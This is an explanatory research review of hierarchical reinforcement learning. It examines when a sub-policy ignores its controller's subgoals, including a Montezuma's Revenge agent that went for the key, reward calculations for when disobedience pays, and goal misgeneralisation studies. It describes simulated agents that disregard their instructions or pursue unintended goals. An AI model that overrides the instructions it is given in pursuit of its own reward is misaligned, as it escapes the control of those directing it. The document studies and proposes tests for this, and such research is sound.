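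Recording the goal reward during ordinary play would not be enough to fill this gap, because of how the controller in FeUdal Networks learns. When the agent does better than expected, the update turns the subgoal towards the direction in which the agent actually moved, even if the sub-policy was not following the subgoal. Dayan and Hinton's managers would have ignored a success achieved this way. The update could therefore teach the controller to set subgoals that match what the sub-policy would do anyway, and the goal reward would be high even though the sub-policy was not responding to the subgoal. Vezhnevets and colleagues justify the update by assuming that the agent's movements cluster around the requested direction, and they expect the goal reward to make this roughly true. The task reward can work against that assumption whenever the agent can score points by moving in another direction.

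### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

Manenti and Iannelli kept the goal reward in their grid of rooms and added the task reward with a weight of ζ, so β = ζ/(1+ζ). The agent learned faster with some task reward than with none. However, the target tile never moved, so a sub-policy that earned the task reward could have learned to head for the tile regardless of its subgoal. The learning curves would have looked just as good.

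The transfer test, in which the tile did move, used a sub-policy trained on goal reward alone. A sub-policy that had learned to head for the tile's old location might have been harder to redirect, but the experiment did not test this.

*Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative Air-Ground Delivery in Urban System* (Lei, Ma and colleagues, 2026) makes the opposite comparison, removing the goal reward and keeping the task reward. Its system assigns delivery orders to a mixed fleet of drones and ground vehicles. For each order, the controller chooses a vehicle type, and the lower level then scores the individual vehicles. The lower level earns the system's overall reward plus α times a goal reward. The overall reward depends mainly on orders matched, picked up and delivered. The goal reward is positive if the order goes to the vehicle type the controller favoured, and negative otherwise.

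In simulations based on order data from Shanghai and Chengdu, the system completed noticeably fewer pickups and deliveries without the goal reward. Lei and colleagues explain that the overall reward depends on the whole fleet, so it gives the lower level only a noisy signal about which of its choices helped. The goal reward gives it feedback on each order. They did not test the goal reward alone, so their experiment does not show what the task reward adds to it.

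Disobedience would be unusually easy to measure in this system, because the goal reward already depends on whether each order went to the type of vehicle the controller chose. The published results report pickups, deliveries and computing time, but not how often the lower level overrode that choice.

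## The Montezuma's Revenge agent that ignored a changed subgoal

The scores of FeUdal Networks and Director don't show how closely their sub-policies followed instructions. Dilokthanakul and colleagues measured scores but also looked at what their agent did on the screen, and their screenshots show it ignoring a changed subgoal. An update they added to the paper later in 2017 raises the question of whether the controller had contributed much.

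### Patches and features

The team built two versions of the agent, which differ in what a subgoal is.

The *pixel-control* agent is the version with 36 screen patches and a null option. The designers shrink the screen to 84×84 pixels, so each patch measures 14×14. At each step, the goal reward for patch k is

r_goal(k) = η · (change in patch k) / (change in the whole screen)

Here "change" means the sum of the squared pixel differences between two consecutive frames, and η is a scaling factor of 0.05. If the character jumps up and down inside the patch and accounts for 80% of the change on the screen, the sub-policy earns 0.04 for that step. An enemy moving outside the patch lowers the reward, even if the character does the same thing.

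In the *feature-control* agent, the subgoals come from the agent's own neural network. The network's second layer has 32 filters, each of which responds to a learned visual pattern. The controller picks one filter, and the sub-policy earns reward for changing that filter's average response, measured as a share of the change across all 32. The scaling factor is again 0.05.

Training shapes the filters, so they can come to represent things that matter in the game. In one room, a filter responded only when the character picked up a sword. Choosing that filter in effect made getting the sword the subgoal. Early in training, however, the filters represent nothing useful, so the subgoals are meaningless. The pixel-control agent learned faster, but the feature-control agent generally scored higher after 100 million frames.

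### Five values of β

Dilokthanakul and colleagues tested whether the controller's influence helped by training both versions with β at 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. They ran each setting four times and used four Atari games: Montezuma's Revenge (where points are rare), Q*bert (where they are frequent), Frostbite and Private Eye.

The feature-control agent with β = 0.75 beat the other agents in Montezuma's Revenge and Frostbite and was competitive with them in Q*bert and Private Eye. The paper describes 0.75 as the best value in all four games, though the lead was clear in only two. With β = 0.25, the agents did worse than the flat agent in Q*bert, which Dilokthanakul and colleagues attribute to too much influence from the controller in a game where points are plentiful. With β = 1, the agent matched the flat one, which suggests that the extra network components made little difference by themselves.

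At β = 0, the agents did very poorly. HIRO and Director both performed well on goal reward alone, but their subgoals could express more. A patch subgoal only requires pixels to change in a certain place, so a character can satisfy it by jumping on the spot. The poor result is therefore mostly evidence about patch subgoals rather than about sub-policies that follow their controller in general.

The length of each training update mattered about as much as β. In the sweep, each update covered 20 steps of the sub-policy's play. With 100-step updates and β still at 0.75, the feature-control agent scored much higher in Montezuma's Revenge but dropped to the flat agent's level in Frostbite. In Montezuma's Revenge, it roughly matched the best score of FeUdal Networks after fewer than a fifth as many observations. This comparison is approximate because the two teams used different versions of the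 Atari software, one of which skips frames at random.

### The changed patch

The screenshots come from the pixel-control agent, whose subgoals are much easier to interpret than learned filters. A white square marks the patch the controller chose.

In the first sequence, the character moves to the chosen patch in the opening room of Montezuma's Revenge and jumps around inside it, which is a sensible way to earn the goal reward. In the second, which Dilokthanakul and colleagues present as five screenshots of the agent collecting the key, the sub-policy ignores a change of subgoal. The controller first selects a patch over a ladder that the character must climb to get the key, and the character goes there. The controller then selects a different patch, but the character continues to the key instead.

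Dilokthanakul and colleagues approve of this behaviour. They use the sequence to argue that a sub-policy should earn the task reward as well as the goal reward, because this leaves the agent flexible and "not completely at the mercy of the meta-controller". In their conclusion, they add that if the lower level receives some task reward, designers can use incomplete or rough subgoals, since the sub-policy can fine-tune its behaviour to score points. Subgoals then only need to be useful for exploring.

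Judged by the game's score, they have a good case, because the key is worth points. The controller also learns only from points, so taking the key did not conflict with any separate goal of the controller.

The sequence can also be read as a loss of control. The controller can influence the game only by changing the subgoal, and here the change had no visible effect. The null option would not have helped, because it removes the goal reward and leaves the key as attractive as before. The controller may also learn the wrong lesson. It learns from the points earned while a subgoal is in force, so if the character picks up the key under the new patch, training tends to credit that patch with the key. The controller could then become more likely to choose a subgoal that the sub-policy ignored, whereas Dayan and Hinton's managers would have discarded this result.

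The favourable reading of the sub-policy is based on the score, and the other reading is based on whether the controller's choice made a difference. The distinction matters in practice only if a subgoal can reflect something the score leaves out, and this agent's subgoals could not.

### What five screenshots can establish

The evidence is a single sequence that the team picked as an illustration. The paper doesn't report how often the sub-policy ignored a changed subgoal or which value of β the agent in the screenshots used. If the task reward explains the behavior, β must have been above 0. Dilokthanakul and colleagues give 0.75 as the example setting in their published code, but do not connect it to the screenshots.

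Another problem is that the first patch lay on the ladder that leads to the key, so the controller and the task reward both favoured going there. A sub-policy that ignored subgoals and always headed for the key would also have gone to the ladder first. The second sequence alone therefore cannot distinguish a sub-policy that stopped following its controller from one that never followed it. The first sequence is some evidence against the latter, since jumping around in a patch earns no points and is hard to explain without the goal reward.

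Even if the sub-policy usually followed its subgoals, it may not have compared the new patch with the key and chosen the key. At least three other processes could have produced the same pictures.

The new patch may have offered almost no goal reward, because some parts of the screen are solid wall, where the character cannot change the pixels. If the controller picked such a patch, the sub-policy would have lost hardly any goal reward by going elsewhere, and even a small weight on the task reward would have sent it to the key. It would still have failed to carry out the subgoal, but a sub-policy that ignores an impossible subgoal might well follow one it can achieve. At β = 0.75, whether the subgoal was achievable might not have mattered much, because the key was worth as much as 60 steps of perfect performance on a subgoal.

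The sub-policy may also never have learned what to do with that subgoal in that place. With so many subgoals to learn, the agent may have had little practice with this patch while standing near the ladder. If it had usually gone on to the key from there, the network could have learned to do so whatever the subgoal. In that case, more practice might fix this without any change to β.

Finally, the character may only have been taking a detour. The description ends at the key. If enough of the 100 steps remained, the sub-policy could have collected the key and then gone to the new patch, earning both rewards.

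A fairly simple experiment could tell these explanations apart. Researchers could save the game when the controller changes the patch, restart it from there many times with each of the 37 subgoals, and record where the character goes. If the character takes the key under every subgoal, the sub-policy is unresponsive in that state. If the character takes the key only when the patch is distant or unreachable, the sub-policy is responding to the subgoal but giving it too little weight. Repeating the test at several values of β would show whether the task reward was responsible. The paper reports no such test. Its suggestions for future work include subgoals of variable length and a measure of how well the agent has learned to control its environment, but neither would count ignored subgoals.

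### A flat agent with the same reward

The sweep over β had a weakness as a test of the controller. Lowering β gives the sub-policy a stronger incentive to follow subgoals and also gives the network more goal reward to learn from. In a game where points are rare, that extra reward could help regardless of what chooses the subgoals. A better score at β = 0.75 than at β = 1 could therefore come from either effect.

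In an update dated 22 November 2017, Dilokthanakul and colleagues reported a more direct comparison, in which they trained a flat agent, with no controller, on the same mixture of task reward and feature-control reward. In Montezuma's Revenge, it performed as well as the two-level agent. They concluded that the controller's decisions "do not significantly contribute to the success" of the feature-control agent, and that the feature-control reward had helped mainly by teaching the network useful features.

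This reverses part of the paper's original argument. The first version credited some of the improvement to exploration, on the theory that a controller can send the character to one part of the room after another for long stretches. For the 2019 journal version, Dilokthanakul and colleagues rewrote the abstract to say that the goal reward was crucial and that most of the benefit seems to come from the representations the network learned. Dilokthanakul's 2019 doctoral thesis, *Towards better data efficiency in deep reinforcement learning*, which includes this work, also attributes the success in games with sparse rewards to the extra training signal.

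The feature-control formula rewards the agent for changing one chosen filter, as a share of the change in all 32. These shares always add up to the same total, so rewarding every filter equally would give the agent nothing to learn from. The flat agent presumably had some other rule for choosing a filter, but the update doesn't describe it. A two-level agent that picked its subgoals at random would have been a useful third case to compare, because it would have kept the hierarchy and removed only the controller's judgement.

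The result also bears only indirectly on the screenshots, because it concerns the feature-control agent and the screenshots show the pixel-control agent. It also compares scores, not behaviour. A sub-policy could follow every subgoal and still score no better than a flat agent, if the subgoals were no better than what the flat agent would have done by itself. The update does undermine the idea that the agent succeeded by combining good subgoals from the controller with a sub-policy that occasionally had good reason to ignore them. If the subgoals were worth little, then ignoring them did little harm, and this agent is a poor guide to what happens when a sub-policy ignores a controller whose choices matter.

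### Why hierarchy sometimes helps

Two years later, the four researchers who built HIRO and two colleagues examined the same problem on different tasks. In *Why Does Hierarchy (Sometimes) Work So Well in Reinforcement Learning?* (Nachum, Tang and colleagues, 2019), a simulated four-legged robot had to walk through a U-shaped corridor, push an obstacle out of its way, or push a small block to a target, in one case through a maze. Hierarchical agents did well on these tasks while flat agents made almost no progress, and the team wanted to know which part of the hierarchy was responsible.

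They first separated two effects of subgoal length: how many steps of reward the controller learns from at a time, and how long the agent pursues one subgoal while gathering experience. For learning, anything longer than a single step was enough. For gathering experience, longer subgoals tended to help in three of the four tasks, but even an agent that changed its subgoal at every step often did much better than a flat agent.

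Next they trained a flat "shadow" agent alongside HIRO. Each batch of its training data was 70% its own experience and 30% HIRO's, so it benefited from HIRO's exploration without having a controller or subgoals. Once it also learned from rewards summed over three steps, it performed about as well as HIRO, with a slight drop in the corridor task. A flat agent that used the same kind of multi-step reward but had to explore alone had made almost no progress, so HIRO's experience was essential to the shadow agent's performance.

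If exploration was the main benefit, a flat agent with a better way of exploring should do as well as a hierarchical one. Nachum and colleagues tried two methods:

- *Explore & Exploit* uses two flat agents. One learns to earn the task reward and the other learns to reach randomly chosen positions. While they gather experience, the program switches between them at random every few steps, giving the first agent control 80% of the time.
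- *Switching Ensemble* uses five flat agents, all of which learn from the task reward. The program picks one at random every few steps.

Each method matched the hierarchical agents on three of the four tasks. Explore & Exploit did worse at pushing the block through the maze, and Switching Ensemble did worse at pushing the obstacle aside.

Switching Ensemble is the closer parallel to the Atari result. One of the study's hierarchical agents had a controller that chose among five sub-policies, each trained only on the task reward. Switching Ensemble is much the same, except that it chooses at random instead of using a controller. It succeeded on most of the tasks, which suggests that when every sub-policy already pursues the task reward, it may not matter much which one the controller picks. The authors conclude that these tasks do not require a higher-level policy to direct the others.

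The two teams disagree about what replaced the controller's contribution. Dilokthanakul and colleagues credit the features that the network learned, while Nachum and colleagues credit exploration and find that learning in terms of meaningful subgoals made a negligible difference. The tasks may explain the disagreement. The Atari agent had to learn to interpret raw pixels, and an additional reward for changing what it saw could help with that. In the robot tasks, the designers specified subgoals as positions on the floor, partly to keep the problem of learning good subgoals out of the experiment. Both teams agree that a flat agent can reach a similar score if it gets the other benefits of the hierarchy by different means.

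### Where the controller may matter more

Nachum and colleagues limited their conclusions to a few hierarchical designs and a particular set of tasks, and later work supports that caution. Zhou and Kao (2025), in *Flattening Hierarchies with Policy Bootstrapping*, point out that hierarchical agents also outperform flat ones when they learn from a fixed set of recordings, where exploration cannot be the reason because the agent does not explore. In one large maze, a leading hierarchical method reached its goal in 90% of attempts, compared with 16% for a flat policy trained in the usual way.

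Zhou and Kao attribute much of the advantage to the recordings, which contain many good examples of reaching nearby places and few of reaching distant ones. They then trained a flat policy to imitate a sub-policy that had learned to reach nearby subgoals. Across 20 sets of recordings, this flat policy matched or beat the existing methods, including the hierarchical one. Subgoals still helped during training, but the finished agent did not need a controller to supply them.

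A much larger experiment supports keeping the controller. In *Scalable Option Learning in High-Throughput Environments*, Henaff, Fujimoto and colleagues (2025) trained two-level agents on the dungeon game NetHack for 30 billion steps, about 3,000 times as many as in the robot study. These agents clearly outperformed flat ones. The controller chose both which sub-policy to use and how long to use it, and each sub-policy learned from its own reward function. The separate rewards may be important because they encourage the sub-policies to behave differently, and a controller is more useful when its choices lead to different behaviour.

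Nachum and colleagues also did not test whether hierarchy makes it easier to move an agent to a new task. Cristea-Platon and colleagues found that it can, partly because designers can keep the sub-policy unchanged and retrain only the controller. This works only if the sub-policy still changes its behaviour when the subgoal changes, including when the new subgoal leads away from what used to earn points.

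## Why a sub-policy stops following its subgoal

The screenshots from Montezuma's Revenge show a sub-policy not following its subgoal, but they don't show why. The task reward may have been larger than the subgoal reward. The subgoal may have had no effect on the sub-policy's reward, in which case training would not have taught it to use that input. Or the two rewards may have conflicted so rarely in training that the sub-policy never learned what to do when they did. Suitable tests could often distinguish these causes, and a change that corrects one may not correct another.

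### When the task pays more

Suppose the character in the pixel-control agent of Dilokthanakul and colleagues is standing in the patch that the controller has just chosen, and a key is 20 steps away. The distances are invented, but the other settings are the team's own: a discount rate of γ = 0.99, a scaling factor of η = 0.05 for the goal reward, subgoals that last 100 steps, and a cap that makes the key worth 1. Consider two plans:

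- *Key first:* the character reaches the key at step 20, is back in the patch by step 40, and stays there until the subgoal expires at step 100.
- *Patch first:* the character stays in the patch for all 100 steps and reaches the key at step 120.

Both plans collect the key, so waiting only delays the reward. A reward 20 steps away counts for 0.99²⁰ = 0.818 of its full value, and a reward 120 steps away counts for 0.299. Taking the key first therefore increases the task return by 0.519, or 0.519β after weighting.

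The price is 40 steps away from the patch. Let f be the share of the change on the screen that falls inside the patch while the character is there. Each step in the patch earns 0.05f, and the discounted total for the 40 missing steps is

0.05f · (1 − 0.99⁴⁰) / (1 − 0.99) = 1.655f

After weighting, the loss is 1.655f(1−β). Ignoring the order first pays when 0.519β is larger than this, which is the same as

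β/(1−β) > 3.19f

If half the change on the screen falls inside the patch (f = 0.5), taking the key first earns more reward than staying put when β is above about 0.61. At β = 0.75, the value that scored best in the team's experiments, the left-hand side is 3. The reward formula then favours disobeying the controller and taking the key first for any f below 0.94, which means unless the patch contains nearly all the change on the screen.

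The comparison leaves out any goal reward after step 100, when the next subgoal arrives. Under the patch-first plan, the character may miss some of that reward while it fetches the key, which would slightly increase the advantage of taking the key first.

For a key worth R at a distance of d steps, and a subgoal that lasts c steps, the condition becomes

β/(1−β) > ηf(1−γ^(2d)) / [R(1−γ)γ^d(1−γ^c)]

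This holds as long as the character has time to return before the subgoal expires. In the table, one setting changes at a time and f stays at 0.5.

| Change to the example | β above which taking the key first pays |
|---|---|
| None | 0.61 |
| Key 5 steps away | 0.28 |
| Key 40 steps away | 0.77 |
| γ = 0.9 | 0.67 |
| γ = 0.95 | 0.55 |
| γ = 0.999 | 0.91 |
| Subgoal lasts 50 steps | 0.72 |
| Subgoal lasts 200 steps | 0.54 |
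| Goal reward twice as large (η = 0.1) | 0.76 |
| No cap, so the key is worth its full 100 points | 0.016 |

With a discount factor of γ = 0.999, a delay of 100 steps barely reduces the key's value, so the sub-policy loses almost nothing by following its subgoal first. At γ = 0.95, the delay reduces the value more and the threshold falls. At γ = 0.9, the threshold rises again because a key 20 steps away is worth only 12% of its full value even if the character sets off at once. A sub-policy that discounts future rewards less may therefore be more likely to follow its subgoal, but only if the key will still be there later. If the key vanished when the subgoal expired, the threshold would be about 0.5 at both γ = 0.99 and γ = 0.999.

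Longer subgoals lower the threshold because they lengthen the wait, so the slow pace that makes a controller useful for planning also gives the sub-policy more incentive to ignore it. The scale of the rewards matters most. Without the cap, even a sub-policy with 95% of its weight on the goal reward would earn more by taking the key first. A designer who changed how the game awards points could therefore make a sub-policy stop following its subgoal without changing β.

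The value of f also changes during play. At β = 0.7, the character should stay in the patch when f is above about 0.73 and leave when f is below that. The same sub-policy might therefore follow its subgoal in an empty room but not in one full of moving enemies, because their movement reduces the patch's share of the change.

An observer would see the sub-policy follow its subgoals when no points were within reach, leave them when points were close, and often come back afterwards. Removing the key should restore obedience, and so should moving it far enough away. At β = 0.75 and f = 0.5, the better plan is to leave for a key 20 steps away but to stay put if it is 40 steps away. A trained network only approximates the best policy, so its behaviour would probably change gradually with distance rather than switch sharply at the calculated point.

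### When the subgoal has no bearing on the reward

At β = 1 the goal reward disappears. The next screen and the points depend on the current state of the game and the chosen action, not on the subgoal, so the best return the sub-policy can achieve from a given state is the same under every subgoal. A policy that is best under one subgoal is therefore also best under the others. So if the sub-policy sees the full state of the game, at least one optimal policy ignores the subgoal.

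That doesn't guarantee training will find such a policy. When two routes are equally good, a sub-policy could go left under one subgoal and right under another without losing reward. But the reward doesn't preserve this difference, and further training could remove it at any time.

The argument fails when the controller has information that the sub-policy lacks. In a corridor task, for example, a light at the entrance might show which way to turn at the far end. A sub-policy that has no memory of the light when it reaches the turn will choose the correct direction half the time. If the controller still has that information and sets "left" or "right" as the subgoal, following the subgoal raises the task return even without any goal reward. Ahilan and Dayan's game had this structure, since the listener could not see which landmark was the target.

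Vezhnevets and colleagues designed their controller's memory so that it can hold information for longer than the sub-policy's ordinary memory. They split it into ten groups and update one group at each step, in rotation, so each group changes only every tenth step.

In such cases, the sub-policy uses the subgoal as evidence about where the reward is and has no separate incentive to follow the controller. If a new controller started sending it the wrong way down the corridor, more training on the task reward would teach it to ignore the subgoal.

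A controller whose subgoals have no effect also stops learning anything useful. It learns by comparing the returns that follow different subgoals. If the sub-policy ignores them all, the expected return is the same for each, and any difference in the results is luck. Suppose the agent averages 10 points whatever the subgoal, but happens to score 12 after "door" and 8 after "ladder". The update makes "door" more likely even though it is no better than "ladder", and the next batch of games may reverse the change. The subgoals drift and become less informative, which removes any reason the sub-policy had to use them as hints.

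With β below 1, the sub-policy earns some reward for following even an arbitrary subgoal. If that reward is enough to change its behaviour, the controller's choices affect the outcome again, and the controller can learn from the results.

A sub-policy that has stopped using its subgoal would behave the same whatever subgoal it was given, even where no points were available. Its score could still be excellent. The controller might seem to choose subgoals at random, or it might have settled on one for no obvious reason.

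### Two ways for a hierarchy to collapse

Bacon, Harb and Precup (2016), in *The Option-Critic Architecture*, built an agent that corresponds to β = 1. Its controller chooses among a few *options*, which are sub-policies that each have their own rule for when to hand back control. The controller, the sub-policies and the stopping rules all learn from the task reward, and the designers specify only the number of options.

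This can produce a sensible division of labour. Bacon and colleagues trained the agent with two options on the submarine game Seaquest, and one option specialised in moving up while the other specialised in moving down. With eight options, the agent beat the original deep Q-network in three of the four Atari games they tried.

However, Vezhnevets and colleagues report that options trained this way tend to become trivial, with either one option doing the whole task or the controller switching options at every step. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning in Multi-Goal Spatial Navigation with Autonomous Mobile Robots* (2025) describes the same two outcomes and notes that both amount to ordinary flat learning. An option that never stops is just a single policy, and an option that lasts one step is no different from an action.

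*Diversity-Enriched Option-Critic* (2020) offers an explanation for the first outcome. In any state, only the option that currently looks best gets updated. It improves while the others stay as they were, so the controller picks it more often, until it dominates the task and none of the other options is any good.

The second outcome comes from the stopping rule. At each state, training compares the value of continuing with the current option to that of the best available option. Liu and Jing (2026) explain in *When Do Options Help?* that, because the current option's value can at most equal the best one's, the update can make stopping more likely but never less likely. Bacon and colleagues had noticed that options became shorter during training and said this was to be expected, since an agent can in principle solve any task with single actions.

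They countered this by adding 0.01 to the difference between the current option's value and the best option's. If the best option is worth 1 and the current one 0.995, the difference is −0.005, which would make stopping more likely. Adding 0.01 changes it to +0.005, which makes stopping less likely. The agent then tends to keep an option unless another is better by more than 0.01.

The problem arises because the agent is still learning the options. Klissarov and colleagues note that when the options are fixed, letting the controller interrupt one whenever a better choice exists does at least as well as making it wait for the option to finish. Options that share the same reward also don't have to collapse. *The Termination Critic* (2019) trained the stopping rules to make each option's outcome predictable, separately from the task reward, and found that this kept the options from becoming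 copies of one another.

Liu and Jing also tested whether it matters that the controller commits to an option for several steps. They used a small grid of four rooms in which the agent receives a penalty for every step until it reaches a goal. With the learned stopping rule, increasing the number of options from one to eight reduced the expected number of steps from 962.5 to 117.4. Adding options helped almost as much when every option had to stop after a single step, with the expected number falling from 963.2 to 122.5.

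The extra options helped because the individual sub-policies were faulty. In one version of the grid, a typical option was stuck on a wrong action in about 59% of the squares, and this figure hardly changed with the number of options. But the probability that *every* option was wrong in the same square fell from 59% with one option to 4% with eight, so the controller could work around many of the faults. Even with eight options, though, it picked a faulty option when a good one was available in 43% of all squares.

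Liu and Jing then made the lower level try random actions 10% of the time during training. An agent with a single option reached the goal in 36.5 steps on average, while an agent with eight took 85. Once the sub-policies worked properly, having to choose among them slowed the agent down. Most of this evidence comes from one small grid, but it fits with Nachum and colleagues' finding that switching at random between agents trained on the task reward did about as well as a controller on most of their robot tasks.

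The two forms of collapse make different levels redundant. If one option does everything, the lower level takes over the task, and if options switch at every step, the controller makes all the decisions. A shared reward alone does not determine which level becomes redundant.

*Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a case in which the lower level became redundant. One language-model agent planned how to solve a mathematics problem, another carried out the reasoning, and both learned from whether the final answer was correct. To measure each agent's influence, the team blocked the model's access to one message and recorded how much its predictions for the next message changed. The reasoning agent's influence dropped markedly during training. It often summarised or copied the plan, or returned a blank, leaving the planner to do nearly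 all the work. Accuracy on a standard set of problems fell from 75.0% before training to 74.4% afterwards.

Zhang and colleagues trace part of the problem to a formula that divides each update by the number of turns in the conversation. If two conversations reach the same correct answer, one in two turns and the other in four, each turn of the shorter one gets twice the weight. This favours short conversations, and conversations in which one agent contributed little tended to be short. Removing the division reduced the problem but did not eliminate it. Details of the training algorithm can affect how much work each level does, even when both earn the same reward.

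### When training rarely separates the two rewards

Conflicts between the subgoal and the task reward may be rare in training, because the controller also learns from the task reward. If so, a sub-policy that follows its subgoals and one that heads for the nearest points will behave alike most of the time, and training will rarely favour one over the other.

The earlier example shows how weak the signal can be. At β = 0.25 and f = 0.5, taking the key first instead of staying in the patch lowers the sub-policy's return by about 0.49. Suppose such a conflict arises for one subgoal in every 100. A sub-policy that disobeys every time loses only about 0.005 per subgoal on average, or 0.4% of the 1.19 it could earn by spending the full 100 steps in the patch. Obeying still earns more, but a difference that small could easily disappear in the noise of training.

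A sub-policy can form the same habit without any task reward if the controller always sends it from the ladder to the key. Reward hiding removes the incentive to ignore subgoals, but it does not guarantee that the sub-policy has learned to distinguish one subgoal from another. The problem may only appear when someone else sets the subgoals, or when the task changes and the controller has to send the sub-policy somewhere new.

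This is close to what researchers call *goal misgeneralisation*, in which an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue the wrong goal. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) gave the first experimental demonstrations in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They trained an agent on a platform game that rewarded it for reaching a coin, which was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent still avoided obstacles competently, but it generally ran past the coin to the end of the level.

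In another game from Langosco and colleagues, the agent earned its reward by opening chests, and each chest used up a key. During training there were twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key made sense. When there were instead twice as many keys as chests, the agent still tended to collect all the keys before opening the remaining chests, although it could use only half of them.

For a sub-policy, reaching the subgoal corresponds to reaching the coin, and going where the points usually are corresponds to running to the end of the level. The parallel is imperfect because the platform agent earned nothing just for reaching the end of the level, while a sub-policy with a mixed reward earns something for points. Some of its departures from the subgoal may therefore be an accurate response to its reward rather than a mistaken generalisation.

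Training levels that separate the two goals can help even when they are rare. In the platform game, placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly improved the agent's behaviour. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) shows that small percentages are not always enough. If the return in each level lies between 0 and 1, and the levels that separate the goals make up 1% of training, an agent that pursues the wrong goal in all of those levels and acts optimally in the rest has an average return at most 0.01 below the best possible. Training that stops within 0.01 of the best possible average could therefore settle on that agent. The paper's theorem establishes only that this can happen, since it makes no assumption about which of the policies within that margin training will find.

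The experiments used a simulated mouse in a maze and varied the share of separating levels from 0.001% to 10%. When the cheese was usually in the top left corner, ordinary training produced a mouse that went to the corner instead of the cheese until the share reached about 10%. A new version of the keys-and-chests game had a similar threshold. When the cheese was usually on a dish, about 1% was enough for the mouse to learn to go to the cheese. These were all flat agents, so the percentages may not carry over to conflicts between a subgoal and the task reward. But they suggest that the necessary share varies widely between tasks, and that a designer can't assume a handful of conflicts will be enough.

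It is also hard to predict which goal an agent will learn when more than one goal fits its training. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent that had to visit coloured spheres in an order it didn't know. During training, it could follow an expert bot that visited them in the correct order. The researchers then replaced the expert with a bot that used a wrong order. The agent followed the new bot and was penalised repeatedly, even though it could observe its current reward. Following the bot had also earned the reward in training, and the agent had learned to follow the bot rather than to pursue the reward.

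A sub-policy trained without enough conflicts might also become too obedient. Langosco and colleagues expect agents to pick up whichever goal is easier to learn, for example because it depends on simpler features or gives more frequent feedback. On that reasoning, a sub-policy might learn to follow subgoals in Montezuma's Revenge, where points are rare and the goal reward arrives at almost every step, and to pursue points in a game like Q\*bert, where they are plentiful. Nobody appears to have tested this.

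An agent's progress can also put it in a situation that its training didn't cover. Shah and colleagues trained an agent to collect apples while monsters chased it, and gave it shields that could destroy them. The training episodes lasted only 25 steps, and monsters were almost always present. In episodes of 200 steps, the agent often destroyed all the monsters but kept collecting shields it no longer needed, so it collected fewer apples. Training on episodes of 100 steps fixed this. A sub-policy that has practised mainly in the first room of a game could have the same problem when it reaches the second, even with the same controller and β.

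A sub-policy with this problem would seem reliable in ordinary play but fail when given unusual subgoals. Removing the key would help distinguish it from a sub-policy that ignores its subgoal because the task reward is larger. If it has learned to go to a particular place, it may still go there when the key is gone, much as the platform agent ran to the end of the level when the coin was no longer there. Another test would be to train the sub-policy further on conflicts between subgoal and task, with β unchanged. It should start to follow the subgoal if its reward favoured doing so and it had only lacked practice. If the task reward was larger, the extra training would make it better at pursuing the task instead.

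## Designs and tests for keeping the lower level responsive

Researchers cannot tell from a good score whether a sub-policy follows its subgoals, so they need to test this separately. These tests also measure how well each proposed remedy works.

### Tests that look past the score

The simplest test is to hold one subgoal fixed and watch what the agent does. Vezhnevets and colleagues did this with FeUdal Networks in Seaquest, a submarine game. They recorded the subgoals that the controller set during ordinary play, then fed one of them to the sub-policy for a whole episode. They averaged the submarine's position over the episode to make a heat map. Different subgoals kept the submarine in different parts of the sea, and one made it surface for air. They ran a similar test in a 3D water maze, where the agent must find a hidden platform in a round pool. They held randomly generated subgoals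 for 200 steps each and plotted the agent's path under each one.

These tests are good evidence that the sub-policy was responsive. They show little about what it did when the controller's instructions conflicted with the task reward, because a heat map averages over moments when points were within reach and moments when they were not. A submarine that mostly stayed near the bottom might still have left whenever it could score.

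Restarting a saved game under different subgoals gives a clearer result, and this test could have explained the Montezuma's Revenge screenshots. The tester has to wait for each new subgoal to take full effect. FeUdal Networks adds up the last ten subgoals before using them, so a new one takes about ten steps to replace the old ones completely. If the new subgoal points in the opposite direction from the old ones, they nearly cancel out after about five steps, and the sub-policy briefly acts almost at random. A tester who looked only at those steps might wrongly conclude that the sub-policy had ignored the change.

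A third test measures how much information the action carries about the subgoal, given the state:

I(A; G | S) = H(A | S) − H(A | S, G)

H stands for entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits. The first term is the uncertainty about the action given only the state, and the second is the uncertainty given both the state and the subgoal. If the subgoal doesn't help predict the action, the result is zero.

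The table applies this measure to four invented sub-policies for an agent standing between a coin and a door. The controller picks the coin as the subgoal half the time and the door the other half, so the maximum is 1 bit. The second row uses the probabilities from the earlier example of a sub-policy that responds to its subgoal but nearly always goes for the coin.

| Behaviour of the sub-policy | Information | Compliance |
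|---|---|---|
| Always goes to the coin | 0 bits | 50% |
| Goes to the door 1.1% of the time under "coin" and 4.7% under "door" | 0.009 bits | 52% |
| Always goes where the subgoal says | 1 bit | 100% |
| Always goes to the other object | 1 bit | 0% |

The last sub-policy gets full marks for information and never complies, so this is a measure of responsiveness only.

Trivial differences can also produce a high value. Ahmad, Nakisa and Rastgoo (2026) make this point in *Partner-Aware Hierarchical Skill Discovery for Robust Human-AI Collaboration* about a related quantity, the information that the agent's *states* carry about its current skill. With six skills, this is at most about 2.6 bits, and an agent can reach that limit through small, repeatable differences in how it moves. For example, a character might take one step left under "coin" and one step right under "door", then head for the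 coin in both cases. Its first step fully identifies the subgoal, but the subgoal doesn't affect where it ends up.

For conflict, the most useful test is to measure compliance separately in cases where the subgoal and the task reward agree and in cases where they don't. Suppose a sub-policy complies 95% of the time when they agree and 30% of the time when they conflict. If 8% of cases involve a conflict, its overall compliance is

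0.92 × 95% + 0.08 × 30% = 89.8%

An overall compliance rate of about 90% hides how often the lower level disobeys when a subgoal conflicts with earning points. Recording more ordinary play would reveal this slowly, because only about eight in 100 subgoals would involve a conflict. Testers can create conflicts more efficiently by choosing subgoals that lead away from points within reach. Repeating each case with the points removed then shows how much of the disobedience the points caused.

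### Building the subgoal into the network

Vezhnevets and colleagues tried to rule out one kind of failure through the structure of the network. A standard layer would convert the subgoal g into a shorter list of numbers, w, by computing

w = Mg + b

where M is a matrix of learned weights and b is a learned constant, called a bias. If training reduced M to zero, w would equal b whatever the subgoal was, and the sub-policy could play the whole game without using its instructions. FeUdal Networks leaves out b. If M is zero, then w is zero too, every action gets the same score, and the agent moves at random. The network therefore has to use the subgoal to do any better than chance.

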